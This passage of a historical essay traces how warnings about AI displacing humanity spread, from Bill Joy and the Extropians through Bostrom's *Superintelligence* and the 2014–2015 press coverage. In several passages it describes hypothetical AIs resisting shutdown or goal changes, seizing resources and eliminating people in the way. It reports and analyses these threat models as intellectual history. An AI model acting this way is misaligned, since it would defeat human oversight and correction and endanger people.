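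Chaudhry (2000) reported in *Valley to Bill Joy* (Wired News, 5 April) that Silicon Valley was mostly indifferent to Joy's warning. Moravec told her that Joy's call to give up certain technologies was futile. Joy thought "ordinary people" understood him better than his colleagues did. *Wired* printed replies from 85 readers in its July issue. Most were favourable, according to *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), written by an Extropian who was disappointed by them. The letters are weak evidence of what the public believed, because only people who cared enough wrote in and the editors chose which replies to print.

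Neither the *Times* nor the *Post* relied on an advocacy group for the story, and some enthusiasts learned of Joy's article from the press. On 15 March Fehlinger (2000), in *Bill Joy*, complained about it to the Extropians' mailing list, though he knew of it only from those two newspapers. A subscriber to another list had already posted Garreau's report on the morning it appeared. Ideas did pass from thinkers to the press, as in the staged account, but through Joy, a famous engineer.

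### Two replies to Joy

In April, John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, answered Joy in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000). They argued that he foresaw the technology but overlooked the people who would slow it down. In the 1950s, enthusiasts had expected a nuclear reactor in every home, but protesters, regulators and treaties greatly slowed the industry. A longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), adds that experts in 1974 predicted some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, when there were in fact about 100.

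Genetically modified food had met similar resistance much faster. The company behind StarLink, a modified maize, earned less than $1 million from licensing it, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the maize contaminated other crops. Brown and Duguid also pointed out that nothing replicates in isolation. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys what it needs to spread. They expected artificial replicators to be fragile and to depend on environments that people control.

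They were right that Joy had left most of society out of his argument. But the restraints they described often worked only after something had gone wrong, and two of their examples were the people living near Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, where there had been serious reactor accidents. Joy feared an accident that nobody could undo. He also told Walker that technology was evolving about a thousand times faster than culture, so institutions could not keep up. He gave no basis for that figure, but who was right depends on whether institutions can act in time.

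Brown and Duguid claimed that warnings can prevent what they predict. In their first reply, they wrote that Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply, had helped avert that future by sounding the alarm. Their second reply undermines this claim. In it, they attributed his error to better farming and smaller urban families, and blamed his forecast for the repressive Poor Laws.

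Brown and Duguid's claims about robots have held up worst. They thought computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language, learning and common sense of a five-year-old, but by 2023 chatbots that learn from text were holding fluent conversations. They also cited experts at a robotics conference in 2000 who rated the possibility that robots "will eventually displace human beings" at zero on a scale of zero to five. "Eventually" has no time limit, so it is hard to see how anyone could have known that. Institutions might still restrain capable machines, but they would have less time than Brown and Duguid supposed.

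Kurzweil replied in October and accepted much more of Joy's case. He often defended Joy against people who thought the dangers impossible. But he objected to giving up whole fields, which he thought would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists. He also argued that nanotechnology came from many separate projects to make things smaller, so there was no single programme to stop. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute against building devices that can replicate in a natural environment. In one design, each device would have to fetch its instructions for copying itself from a secure central server.

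For everything else, Kurzweil relied on defence. He noted that computer viruses also replicate, yet the damage they did was less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit people got from computers and networks. He expected a much stronger effort against anything lethal, but that effort might still fail. Engineers learn from each computer virus and restore the damaged machines from copies, but they could not restore people that way after a plague.

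Kurzweil was more convincing about why broad bans fail than about why defence would work. Banning a whole field would be especially hard if anyone could work on it cheaply in a small laboratory, as Joy feared. Kurzweil also asked whether superintelligent robots would stay friendly to people, but did not answer. His safeguards were for germs and tiny machines, so he gave Joy no real reply on species dominance. By late 2003 Joy had moved closer to Kurzweil's position. In an interview that the Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today* quoted with approval, he said that people should "give the good guys a head start".

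### After 2001

Interest lasted about a year. Kilty (2000) reports in *Bill Joy's Fears* that a Princeton newspaper printed a long summary of the article in October 2000, and that the magazine *Brill's Content* put Joy on its list of influential people in November. In February 2001, de Garis (2001) wrote in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* that the issue was "hitting the headlines lately" and bet that it would be on everyone's mind within a few years.

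When Joy left Sun in September 2003, WBUR's *The Future of Technology* (2003), a page for a Boston radio programme, introduced him with an article he had written three years earlier and said that "people paid attention" to it.

The timing of the lull in coverage fits the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed better than it fits the collapse of technology shares. The Nasdaq index peaked on 10 March 2000, three days before the magazine went on sale, so all of the coverage appeared while prices were falling. The attacks and letters also gave reporters a more immediate example of what a few people could do, and it had nothing to do with intelligent machines. De Garis attributes such lulls to stalled progress in building the machines, but this fits less well because computers kept getting faster. These comparisons rest on dates and don't prove a cause.

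Joy also gave the press little new to report. In Wired's *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003), he said he had written two book manuscripts and published neither. The first was a wake-up call, which he said was "obviously not the book we need anymore". He may have meant that the attacks had already woken people. The second offered remedies, but he was not satisfied with them.

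## Advocacy groups: Extropy Institute, Humanity Plus and the Singularity Institute

Extropy Institute, the oldest of these groups, grew out of a magazine. According to Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000), Max More, a British philosophy graduate living in Los Angeles, and his friend Tom Bell launched *Extropy* in 1988 with a print run of 50. The title was their word for the opposite of entropy, and they used it to mean intelligence, order and the capacity to grow. The two men formed the institute in 1990, according to its *Next Steps* (2006). Its *Transhumanist FAQ*, from about 2003, gives the date as 1988, evidently counting from the magazine's launch.

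The Extropy Institute was a tiny organisation. Max More recalled in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter that two graduate students had started it with no money. *The Subculture*, a book chapter on the Extropians, puts the community at a couple of hundred people around 1990. By 1997 a year's membership cost $30, and the magazine had several thousand subscribers. The institute's email list, started in 1991, proved more important than the magazine. Several people who later shaped the argument about AI posted to it, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

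The first link in the staged account, from thinkers to groups, did exist. *Extropy*, Reboil's index of the magazine's 17 issues, lists a review of Moravec's *Mind Children* in the second issue and two articles by Moravec. Goertzel called him a hero of the movement. But Moravec was not warning anyone. Goertzel quotes him telling the critic Mark Dery in 1993 that it did not matter what people did, because they would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

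*Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997), the sheet the institute sent to enquirers, listed developing artificial intelligence among the institute's goals, along with extending life and moving off the planet. The magazine's advertised subjects included smart drugs, artificial wombs and how to abolish income tax. The FAQ included a question about what Extropians think of the dangers of biotechnology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence, but no answer. More than a dozen other questions were also unanswered, so the document seems to have been unfinished, rather than the institute having chosen to avoid the subject. The FAQ did, however, discuss population growth and wilderness preservation at length.

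Newspapers did cover the Extropians. The Observer (1995) put them on its cover in Britain, but the feature was about some Californians' hopes of living for ever, and about freezing the dead, brain implants and robot bodies.

In its last years, the Extropy Institute campaigned against the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a technology until they have reason to think it safe. In 2004 it held an online summit to answer what it called a conservative backlash against technology. The summit led to Max More's *The Proactionary Principle*, which he meant as a replacement for the precautionary principle. It began from the claim that people's freedom to innovate is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". When the institute closed in 2006, it declared its mission "essentially completed". *Chapter's End*, a tribute on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, credited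 it with bringing research on ageing in from the fringes.

### A post about de Garis in 1997

On 28 August 1997 the programmer Hal Finney wrote to the Extropians list about an interview de Garis had given to *Wired*. His post, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997), described de Garis's two camps, the Cosmists, who would build the machines, and the Terrans, who would oppose them. It also compared de Garis's forecast with Moravec's. Both men expected the builders to leave Earth, with their opponents in control of it. Moravec thought a period of stability would follow, in which the machines would develop their skills in space and leave Earth alone. De Garis thought the Terrans would chase the Cosmists into space to destroy them, so the Cosmists would have to arm themselves as fast as they could.

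Finney did not say which of them he believed. He found de Garis's terminology confusing, noted that de Garis was working on an artificial brain of a million neurons, and finished, "Sounds like he's got a ways to go before his machines take over." This was a fair comment on the hardware, since de Garis had been promising a billion neurons. But it did not address de Garis's argument about war, which depended on other people's machines as much as his own.

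Finney got the story from a magazine. According to the staged account, he should have helped pass it to the magazines, but *Wired* interviewed de Garis and Finney read about it afterwards. Some subscribers learned of Bill Joy's article in the same way three years later. One post cannot show what the list as a whole thought of de Garis, but it does show that a well-informed Extropian could read a prediction of war over machine dominance and treat it as news about a delayed engineering project.

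### From the World Transhumanist Association to Humanity Plus

Bostrom and fellow philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. They wanted a more academic and less libertarian body than Extropy Institute. The association claimed several thousand members by the later 2000s and renamed itself Humanity Plus, usually written Humanity+, in 2008.

Its members drew up a Transhumanist Declaration in 1998 and have revised it since. The original opens with the prospect of redesigning the human condition, including ageing and suffering. It then names two possible tragedies: losing the benefits of technology through needless prohibition, and losing intelligent life in a disaster or war involving advanced technologies. Later versions also call for heavy spending to reduce the risk of extinction. Although the declaration addresses these dangers, it has no clause about machines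 displacing people. Where it treats artificial intellects as beings, it promises that transhumanists will care about their well-being.

The group's other output is more about enhancement. In *R.U. Sirius and Jay Cornell, Transcendence*, Lebkowsky (2015) told the two writers, who had both worked on the group's *H+ Magazine*, that the magazine had the same focus as their new book. Reason's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About Transhumanism and the Singularity* says the book covers topics from cancer-curing nanobots to 200-year lifespans. Humanity+'s web page *superlongevity extreme life extension get started* calls the "messages of doom" from opponents of new technology "innocently mistaken" at best and "ethically abhorrent" at worst. The page is mainly about longer lives, and its text seems to come from Extropy Institute, whose 2001 conference it mentions.

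The table of contents of the anthology that More and Vita-More edited in 2013 gives a rough measure of the movement's interests. Two of the book's nine parts are about human enhancement and one, with three of the 42 chapters, is about the singularity. Bostrom had been writing about extinction for a decade by then, but his essay in the book is "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up". Although the singularity chapters include one by Vinge, who did warn of extinction, the book as a whole does not read as a warning about AI.

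The strongest evidence that the association helped to spread concern is its journal. In 2002 the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which the association had started under another name, published Bostrom's paper on existential risks, meaning risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Bostrom, one of the association's founders, included a badly programmed superintelligence on his list. Few newspapers would have noticed the journal, but the paper became a founding text for the people who later studied such risks professionally. The association's public campaigns were mostly about other subjects.

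### How the Singularity Institute changed its mind

On 1 September 1999, Yudkowsky, then 19, asked the Extropians list how Extropy Institute and Drexler's Foresight Institute had begun (Yudkowsky, 1999, *History of ExI and Foresight?*). He wanted to know how many people had started them, where they had found funders and how they had recruited volunteers. He added that readers could surely guess why he was asking.

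Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian Atkins, an entrepreneur, and his wife Sabine. The couple provided its early funding. It was a research charity supported by donors and had no mass membership. Brian Atkins had been posting to the Extropians list since at least December 1997, and Extropy Institute's FAQ lists Sabine Atkins as a member of its advisory team. *The Intelligent Universe*, a magazine article copied to the Black Science Fiction Society's forum, describes the Singularity Institute in its early days as essentially an email list called SL4, with a small readership drawn partly from the Extropians and other transhumanists.

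The Singularity Institute's first aim was to build an AI that could improve itself. That September, Goertzel explained that Yudkowsky saw this as a shortcut past the Extropians' other projects. Someone would write a fairly simple program, a "seed AI", that could repeatedly change its own code to make itself more intelligent, setting off the intelligence explosion Good had described. Once it was more intelligent than people, it could work out nanotechnology and longer life for them.

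Yudkowsky was in a hurry to build a superintelligence because about 150,000 people die every day, and he thought it could prevent most of those deaths. He also assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was right and do it, whatever its builders had intended. He described both beliefs in a series of blog posts in 2008, and by then he considered the second a nearly fatal mistake. A machine could be very good at reaching its goals without having good goals, and more intelligence would only make it better at reaching them. In an example that Bostrom made famous, a machine that hates no one but has been told to make paperclips turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips.

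Once Yudkowsky gave up the second belief, his concern for saving lives, which had been his reason to hurry, became a reason to wait. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people would die during a year's delay. But there were about 6 billion people in 2000, so if the extra year of work lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 60 million lives in expectation, not counting people not yet born. Nobody had a way to measure whether a year's work would lower the risk that much.

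Eliezer Yudkowsky published a long design for "Friendly AI" in 2001, and over the next few years the Singularity Institute moved from programming towards mathematics and argument. It tried to work out how a machine might keep a stable goal while rewriting itself, and it warned that building such a machine carelessly would by default lead to disaster. It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

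By then the institute was at odds with many transhumanists. Weird Things' *singularitarian rebukes the nerd rapture crowd* (2010) reported that Michael Anissimov, the institute's media director, had lost patience with people who sat waiting for technology to solve every human problem. On the other side of the split, Amor Mundi's *james hughes flogs for robot cult* (2009) quotes James Hughes, a former executive director of the World Transhumanist Association, who called people who expected machines to surpass humans a "millennialist Singularitarian subculture". He thought they ranged from naive utopians to fatalists, and that many transhumanists did not belong to the group.

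The second phase of the staged account therefore needs to be divided in two. The membership groups, Extropy Institute and Humanity Plus, mostly promoted human enhancement. The warning about AI came from the Singularity Institute, a much smaller organization that grew out of the same movement and whose founder had originally wanted to speed up the development of superhuman AI.

### De Garis against the institute

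In August 2012, de Garis attacked both kinds of group in an essay that Humanity+ published in its magazine. 33rd Square summarised his five arguments that the Singularity Institute was deluded about controlling artilects.

He first objected that people cannot fix the motives of a creature trillions of trillions of times more capable than they are, and called the hope of doing so "naïve and intellectually contemptible". Two more of his arguments repeated his earlier point that such a machine would be too complex to predict. He also argued that cosmic rays would damage molecular-scale circuits and might turn a friendly artilect into an unfriendly one. Finally, he thought Terran politicians would ban artilects whatever the institute told them, so donors were wasting their money.

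The argument about politicians is the weakest, as 33rd Square's blogger noticed. Governments have never completely contained a technology, and somebody would build the machine anyway. De Garis had no good reply to this, since in his own forecast the Terrans have to start a war to stop artilects from being built. If a ban might fail, research on making artilects safe is worth doing as a backup.

Cosmic rays are a real problem with a fairly ordinary solution. A machine can store its goals in three copies, go by the majority, and repair any copy that disagrees. If each copy of a given bit has a one in a thousand chance of flipping between checks, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two flip is about three in a million. More copies make it smaller. A machine as clever as an artilect would presumably take such precautions if it cared about its goals.

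Yudkowsky had answered the first argument long before. The builders choose the machine's motive before it is superintelligent, so they don't have to outwit it. Afterwards the machine judges any change to itself by the goals it already has. If it cares about people, it will refuse a change that would make it stop caring, because it will see that the changed version would harm them. De Garis had assumed since 1989 that the machine would experiment on itself blindly. Yudkowsky's reply is good but limited, because the machine would protect whatever goal its builders managed to give it, and they have to get that goal right the first time.

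The remaining argument, unpredictability, is much the strongest of the five, and the institute did not dispute it. Yudkowsky also thought that evolved or opaque systems were dangerous, and concluded that people should build AI they could analyse. De Garis thought they would not, and he was right. The leading systems since 2012 have been huge neural networks that engineers do not fully understand, though they train them by calculated adjustments rather than by breeding. In 2020 the institute announced that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

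The blogger at 33rd Square found de Garis's case strong but thought it foolish to continue without even trying to build in safeguards. De Garis, a Cosmist who had spent twenty years trying to build artificial brains, never really explained why he disagreed. He scolded people for thinking they could make such machines safe, but if they could not, that was a reason to stop building them.

### Donors and universities

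The institute's ideas reached influential people, including rich donors, through blogs. Oxford University founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 under Bostrom, according to a Lifeboat Foundation blog post. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist and another regular on the Extropians list, joined him there. In 2006 the Oxford institute sponsored *Overcoming Bias*, a blog on which Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist and fellow Extropian, wrote about errors in human reasoning. Yudkowsky's posts there became the core of LessWrong, which opened in 2009. By then, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was a major donor to the Singularity Institute.

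Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype, read Yudkowsky's essays, arranged to meet him and began giving money too. He also started giving talks. On 30 August 2011 he addressed a conference in Copenhagen organised by the Foundational Questions Institute, a funder of physics research. In Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder wrote that he told the audience he had no doubt people would create an AI superior to themselves in the near future, that he feared it would wipe them out, and that he wished more people would think about it.

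Hossenfelder disagreed and expected AI to take much longer, because a machine would have to run as reliably as a human body for long enough to learn how the world works. She suggested, not very seriously, that people might make themselves indispensable by never giving an AI senses or limbs of its own. She also thought an intelligent species would understand that life is precious and would destroy it only through stupidity, so anyone who wanted to survive AIs had "better make them really intelligent". She also asked why she should mind if a more intelligent species took over, as long as nobody suffered in the process.

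Readers of Hossenfelder's post raised the hypothetical paperclip-making machine in the comments. She answered that a truly intelligent machine would see the value of diversity, because ecosystems with many kinds of life cope better with shocks. One reader replied that the machine would diversify only as long as this helped it make more paperclips. His argument was stronger, because Hossenfelder had assumed that the machine would value the same kind of diversity she did, when it could keep many kinds of factories and mines without keeping any people.

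The talk had reached an expert audience, but at least one listener neither believed the warning nor found the prospect very upsetting. In Copenhagen that summer, however, Tallinn also shared a taxi with Huw Price, a philosopher about to move to Cambridge. In 2012 the two of them and the astronomer Martin Rees founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In 2014 Tallinn and others joined Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the physicists who had set up the Foundational Questions Institute, to start the Future of Life Institute. On this subject, a single conference speaker thus had more effect on institutions than Extropy Institute had in sixteen years.

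Members of a mailing list who were worried about AI found donors, who helped establish the concern in universities. The general public learned of it later, mostly from professors, above all Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. De Garis had instead expected the argument to pass from experts to journalists and then to everyone else.

### TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think all of these groups belong to a single movement. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL, for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, rationalism (the community around LessWrong), effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with the money available) and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions). In an April 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they argued that the seven overlap, share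 founders and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, people who promise a utopia through AI and people who warn of extinction both use an imagined future to justify building AI, and draw attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms.

The evidence that these groups shared people is strong. Yudkowsky modelled his institute on organisations he knew from the Extropians list, and Bostrom founded a transhumanist association and later ran the Oxford institute. Some insiders are proud of this ancestry. *The Future Is Extropian* (2025), by a former administrator of the list, treats Bitcoin, rationalism and the effort to build general AI as one lineage. Its author worked from 2001 to 2003 at a small AI company with Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind. Thiel and Tallinn each gave to the Singularity Institute and invested early in DeepMind, so they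 funded both warnings about AI and some of the work to build it.

Although the groups shared founders, they did not share a doctrine, and members of this supposed movement have contradicted each other for years. Max More wrote against precaution while Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for it. Ben Goertzel, who had been the Singularity Institute's director of research and became vice chair of Humanity+, published an essay in 2010 rejecting what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that an advanced AI without a proof of its friendliness would probably destroy humanity. Goertzel, who wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, is also the main Cosmist that the acronym TESCREAL refers to. Hugo de Garis said in an interview that he and Goertzel had essentially the same vision, but that Goertzel expected artilects (artificial intellects) to arrive peacefully, while he expected a war that would kill billions.

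Critics of the acronym TESCREAL say it groups together different ideologies. Hughes and Eli Sennesh called it a conspiracy theory that combines mutually exclusive ideas. Hughes (2012) had already made a similar argument, tracing how hopes for a technological utopia had combined over the centuries with contradictory political ideologies. Ozy Brennan objected in the magazine *Asterisk* that Gebru and Torres treat the seven ideologies as a monolith. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a Cosmist, despite supposedly being close to them.

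Gebru and Torres are right that these movements share a history, but much less convincing when they treat them as a single ideology. The link to eugenics is weaker still as an argument about AI, because a warning can have disreputable origins and still be correct. Their evidence is a bigger problem for anyone who counts endorsements, because it shows that some of them were not independent. An Oxford philosopher, a Skype millionaire and a popular blog all say that machines may displace humanity, but the first two learned much of the argument from the blog, or from the mailing list where its main author started.

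## The news coverage of 2014 and 2015

In June 2012 Hugo de Garis expected two Hollywood films to make species dominance a mainstream topic by 2014. One was Steven Spielberg's *Robopocalypse*, about a war between people and robots. De Garis was the technical consultant for the other, which Singularity Weblog did not name but described as a major film on species dominance due in 2013. The topic did become mainstream by 2014, but not because of either film.

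Spielberg's studio postponed *Robopocalypse* indefinitely in January 2013, 15 months before its planned release. According to The Express Tribune's *Spielberg postpones expensive sci-fi film 'Robopocalypse'* (2013), a source said that Spielberg was unhappy with the script and with cost estimates of around $160 million. He never made the film. Much later, in an interview quoted in Dark Horizons' *Spielberg’s “Robopocalypse” Was Too Expensive*, he called it "a company-ender", because a studio might not have survived losing that much money.

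The unnamed film may have been Roland Emmerich's *Singularity*, on which Ray Kurzweil was advising. JoBlo's *Roland Emmerich's Singularity delays release as rewrites continue* gave its release date as November 2013, but its hero was a young man made of tiny robots, a premise quite different from AI becoming the dominant species. In September 2013, The Hollywood News' *Roland Emmerich blows up even more stuff in Independence Day 2* still listed it among Emmerich's future projects, but it never reached cinemas.

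*Transcendence*, released in April 2014, fits the theme better. Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind survives in a computer and grows more and more powerful, while opponents of AI murder researchers, much as de Garis's Terrans do. In Gulf Times' *Transcendence raises concerns of the digital age*, Michel Maharbiz, a Berkeley engineer who advised on the film, describes going through the script line by line. But nothing public seems to connect de Garis with either film.

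*Transcendence* cost at least $100 million and took in about $103 million at the box office. Cinemas keep roughly half of that, so the film was not the blockbuster de Garis had hoped for. It still helped start the year's coverage, because four scientists used its release to publish a warning of their own.

### Four scientists and a film

The day after the film *Transcendence* opened in the United States, *The Huffington Post* published an article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. *The Independent* ran a version in Britain on 1 May. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek (2014) began with the film and wrote that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, but that doing so might be "our worst mistake in history".

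They argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that a machine that did so might set off I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. They wrote that AI's short-term effects would depend on who controlled it, and its long-term effects on whether anyone could control it at all. If a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, nobody would reply "OK, call us when you get here", but that was more or less how people were treating AI.

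The comparison is a good argument for preparing, but it depends on assumptions that sceptics dispute. The aliens have announced that they are coming, whereas nobody knew whether or when superintelligent machines would arrive. It also likens the machines to visitors with plans of their own, although people would build them and could decide what to build.

The article is the best evidence so far for the links in the staged account. It credited Good and Vernor Vinge and named four institutes working on the problem, including Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board, as Moss (2014) noted on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty. Tegmark had just co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The idea therefore passed from early thinkers to organised groups and then to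 newspapers, although the groups were research institutes, not the membership organisations described in the staged account.

*The Independent*'s biographical notes listed the authors' professorships, books and prizes but not these connections, so readers could not tell that scientists calling for more research were also advising or running institutes that would do it.

In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, Tegmark credited the article, which the Huffington Post had put at the top of its front page, with setting off the coverage that followed. He had an obvious interest in believing this, but the dates support his claim.

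### *Superintelligence*

Oxford University Press published Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in Britain that July. The book set out the argument behind the warnings at length, in sober academic prose. The main part of the argument combines two claims, which Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, explained in a review for the journal *Futures*.

The first is the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, gives the example of someone as intelligent as Einstein whose only aim is to count the blades of grass in a yard. Such a person would be very odd, but the idea is not contradictory. Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier been hurrying to build a superintelligence, and the same point led him to warn about one instead.

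The second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that very different goals give reasons to do some of the same things. A grass-counting machine can't finish its count if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to keep anyone from changing its goal, since it would then stop counting. More computing power would help it check its results, and more money or materials would let it get better instruments. Like the paperclip machine, it would have a reason to remove people who got in its way, even if it didn't hate them.

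Even a machine told to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips", in an example from Bostrom's Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong. Norbert Wiener had used the story "The Monkey's Paw" to make the same point in 1960. Bostrom also explained why a machine with almost any badly chosen goal would resist correction, which Wiener had not done.

Bostrom's argument is weakest in the step from a machine having a reason to seek power to the machine acting on that reason. His machine pursues one final goal without limit and plans far ahead. A program that stops after one count, or that follows many competing habits as people do, may have little use for more power. Bostrom discussed limited designs, such as an "oracle" that only answers questions, and thought most of them were more dangerous than they look. But he could not know how engineers would build advanced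 AI, and no system in 2014 was much like the machines in his book.

The book also revived Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and gave a formula for it. A system's intelligence improves at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it, which Bostrom called recalcitrance. At some "crossover point", the system supplies most of the effort. If this effort is proportional to the system's intelligence and the difficulty stays the same, each doubling of intelligence doubles the rate of improvement, so growth is exponential. If the difficulty doubles too, the rate stays the same and there is no explosion. The formula shows what the dispute is about, but it cannot settle the dispute without a measurement of the difficulty.

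Brundage collected three objections to this part. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so "there's no one place to improve it", and a single project could not get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding makes a technology improve faster. Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher in deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), thought that growing complexity might limit AI, as it limits human minds. He pointed out that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not more intelligent.

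Hanson's objection weakens Bostrom's picture of one machine taking over the world more than the others do. But a machine could be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. If a program as capable as a human expert had a bad goal, its owners could still run a million copies of it. In 2023, Bengio himself became one of the most prominent people to warn of the danger.

Brundage admired the book and thought it had demolished the "null hypothesis", Bostrom's name for the view that nobody needs to take the risks of future AI seriously yet. He was less impressed by its advice to governments and companies. Bostrom wanted society to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but said little about which were which, or how rival companies might be persuaded to cooperate.

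### Demons, Ebola and the Terminator

Elon Musk, who ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, had already begun to talk about AI. In June 2014 he compared the danger to *The Terminator* on the business channel CNBC, adding that "nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition". In August he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Entis (2014), in *Elon Musk*, collected these remarks after Musk made a third, much more famous one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October.

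Musk had come to speak about space, but an audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI, according to The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*. He answered that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and that "we are summoning the demon". In stories about demons, he said, there is always a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control it. Like Wiener's sorcerer's apprentice, this is a fair warning about overconfidence, but it does not explain why the machine would be hard to control.

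Hawking's best-known statement was just as unplanned. On 2 December the BBC asked him about the new software that helped him speak, which used a simple form of AI. He replied that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quoted this near the top. In the rest of his answer, quoted in Silicon Republic's *Stephen Hawking* (2014), he said that the machine would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate and that people, held back by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

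Those two sentences describe Good's intelligence explosion without naming him. They leave out both of Bostrom's claims, so someone who read only the BBC's report learned that machines might replace people but not why they would do so. Hawking was a cosmologist, not an AI researcher, and his authority on this subject came mostly from his fame.

Newspapers and websites then filled the gap with familiar stories. City AM's *Stephen Hawking* began by saying he had warned of a "robot revolution", though the remarks it reported did not mention robots. Rappler, a news site in the Philippines, compared his scenario to the *Terminator* films. After the spring article, TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* had presented Apple's phone assistant as the threat, though the four scientists had cited Siri only as a sign of how much companies were investing. The blogger Eugene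 Wei quoted the same article with approval under the title *We should take Skynet seriously*, a reference to the computer network in *The Terminator*.

The press treated Musk's "demon" remark similarly. International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* ranked his fear above the two most frightening stories of that autumn. The report also mentioned his call for governments to regulate AI, which was more practical but less suited to a headline. Picture editors often illustrated such stories with the Terminator's metal skull or a robot with red eyes. Tegmark later complained about this because a superintelligence would need only an internet connection and people willing to do what it asked or paid for, not a body.

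The changes matter because each makes Bostrom's argument easier to reject. A reader who thinks the danger comes from angry robots can watch a real robot struggle with a door and stop worrying, but the machine Bostrom describes needs neither anger nor a robot's body. As Brundage complained, many articles claiming to debunk Musk and Bill Gates dwelt on how limited AI still was, when Bostrom's point was that the safety problem might take decades to solve and so needed early research. Brundage's reference list includes a *Business Insider* article with a headline about seven reasons Musk was wrong to think that "Intelligent Robots Will One Day Kill Us All".

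However, people warning about AI had made the connection with films themselves. Musk had brought up *The Terminator*, and four scientists had opened their article with Johnny Depp. In April 2015, NDU Press (2015), the publisher of the US National Defense University, ran an article warning that giving machines human characteristics sells cinema tickets but can mislead policy. It contrasted the malicious robots of *The Terminator* with the misguided military computer in *WarGames* (1983), which nearly starts a nuclear war by trying to win a game. Bostrom's argument is much closer to *WarGames*, but that film gave newspapers no image like the Terminator's metal skull to print.

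### Puerto Rico and the $10 million

In early January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, that brought together AI researchers from universities and companies with economists, lawyers and people who had worried about superintelligence for years. Journalists were not allowed in, because Tegmark wanted researchers to talk without fear of news stories about killer robots the next day.

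The meeting produced an open letter, which the institute published about a week later with a longer list of research questions. The letter was very mild and did not mention extinction. The signatories wrote that AI's potential benefits were huge and that researchers should work on making systems robust and beneficial as well as more capable. "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do," they added. The research list covered unemployment, law, weapons, computer security and how people could keep control of a very capable system.

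The letter was mild enough that many researchers could sign it. The signers included the founders of DeepMind, along with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, the three best-known figures in deep learning. LeCun has never accepted Bostrom's conclusions, so his signature shows that signing did not require agreeing with them. CNET nevertheless told its readers that AI experts had signed a letter to protect mankind from machines.

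Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research, a gift it announced on 15 January. That July it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications. Several teams wanted to teach machines what people value by having them observe human behaviour. Others worked on getting AI systems to explain their decisions, or on keeping weapons under human control. Brundage reported that $1.5 million of Musk's gift would go towards a centre led by Bostrom.

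The warnings of 1960 and 2000 had not led to action on a comparable scale. The money was still very little compared with the $400 million or more that Google had reportedly paid for one company, DeepMind, a year earlier.

Like Szilard and Einstein in 1939, Musk also helped to start the kind of project he feared so that somebody else would not develop the technology first. In December 2015 he and several partners founded OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory, partly because he did not trust Google with AI. Its backers pledged $1 billion, a hundred times what he had given for safety research, but the laboratory received only a fraction of it.

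### Why this time?

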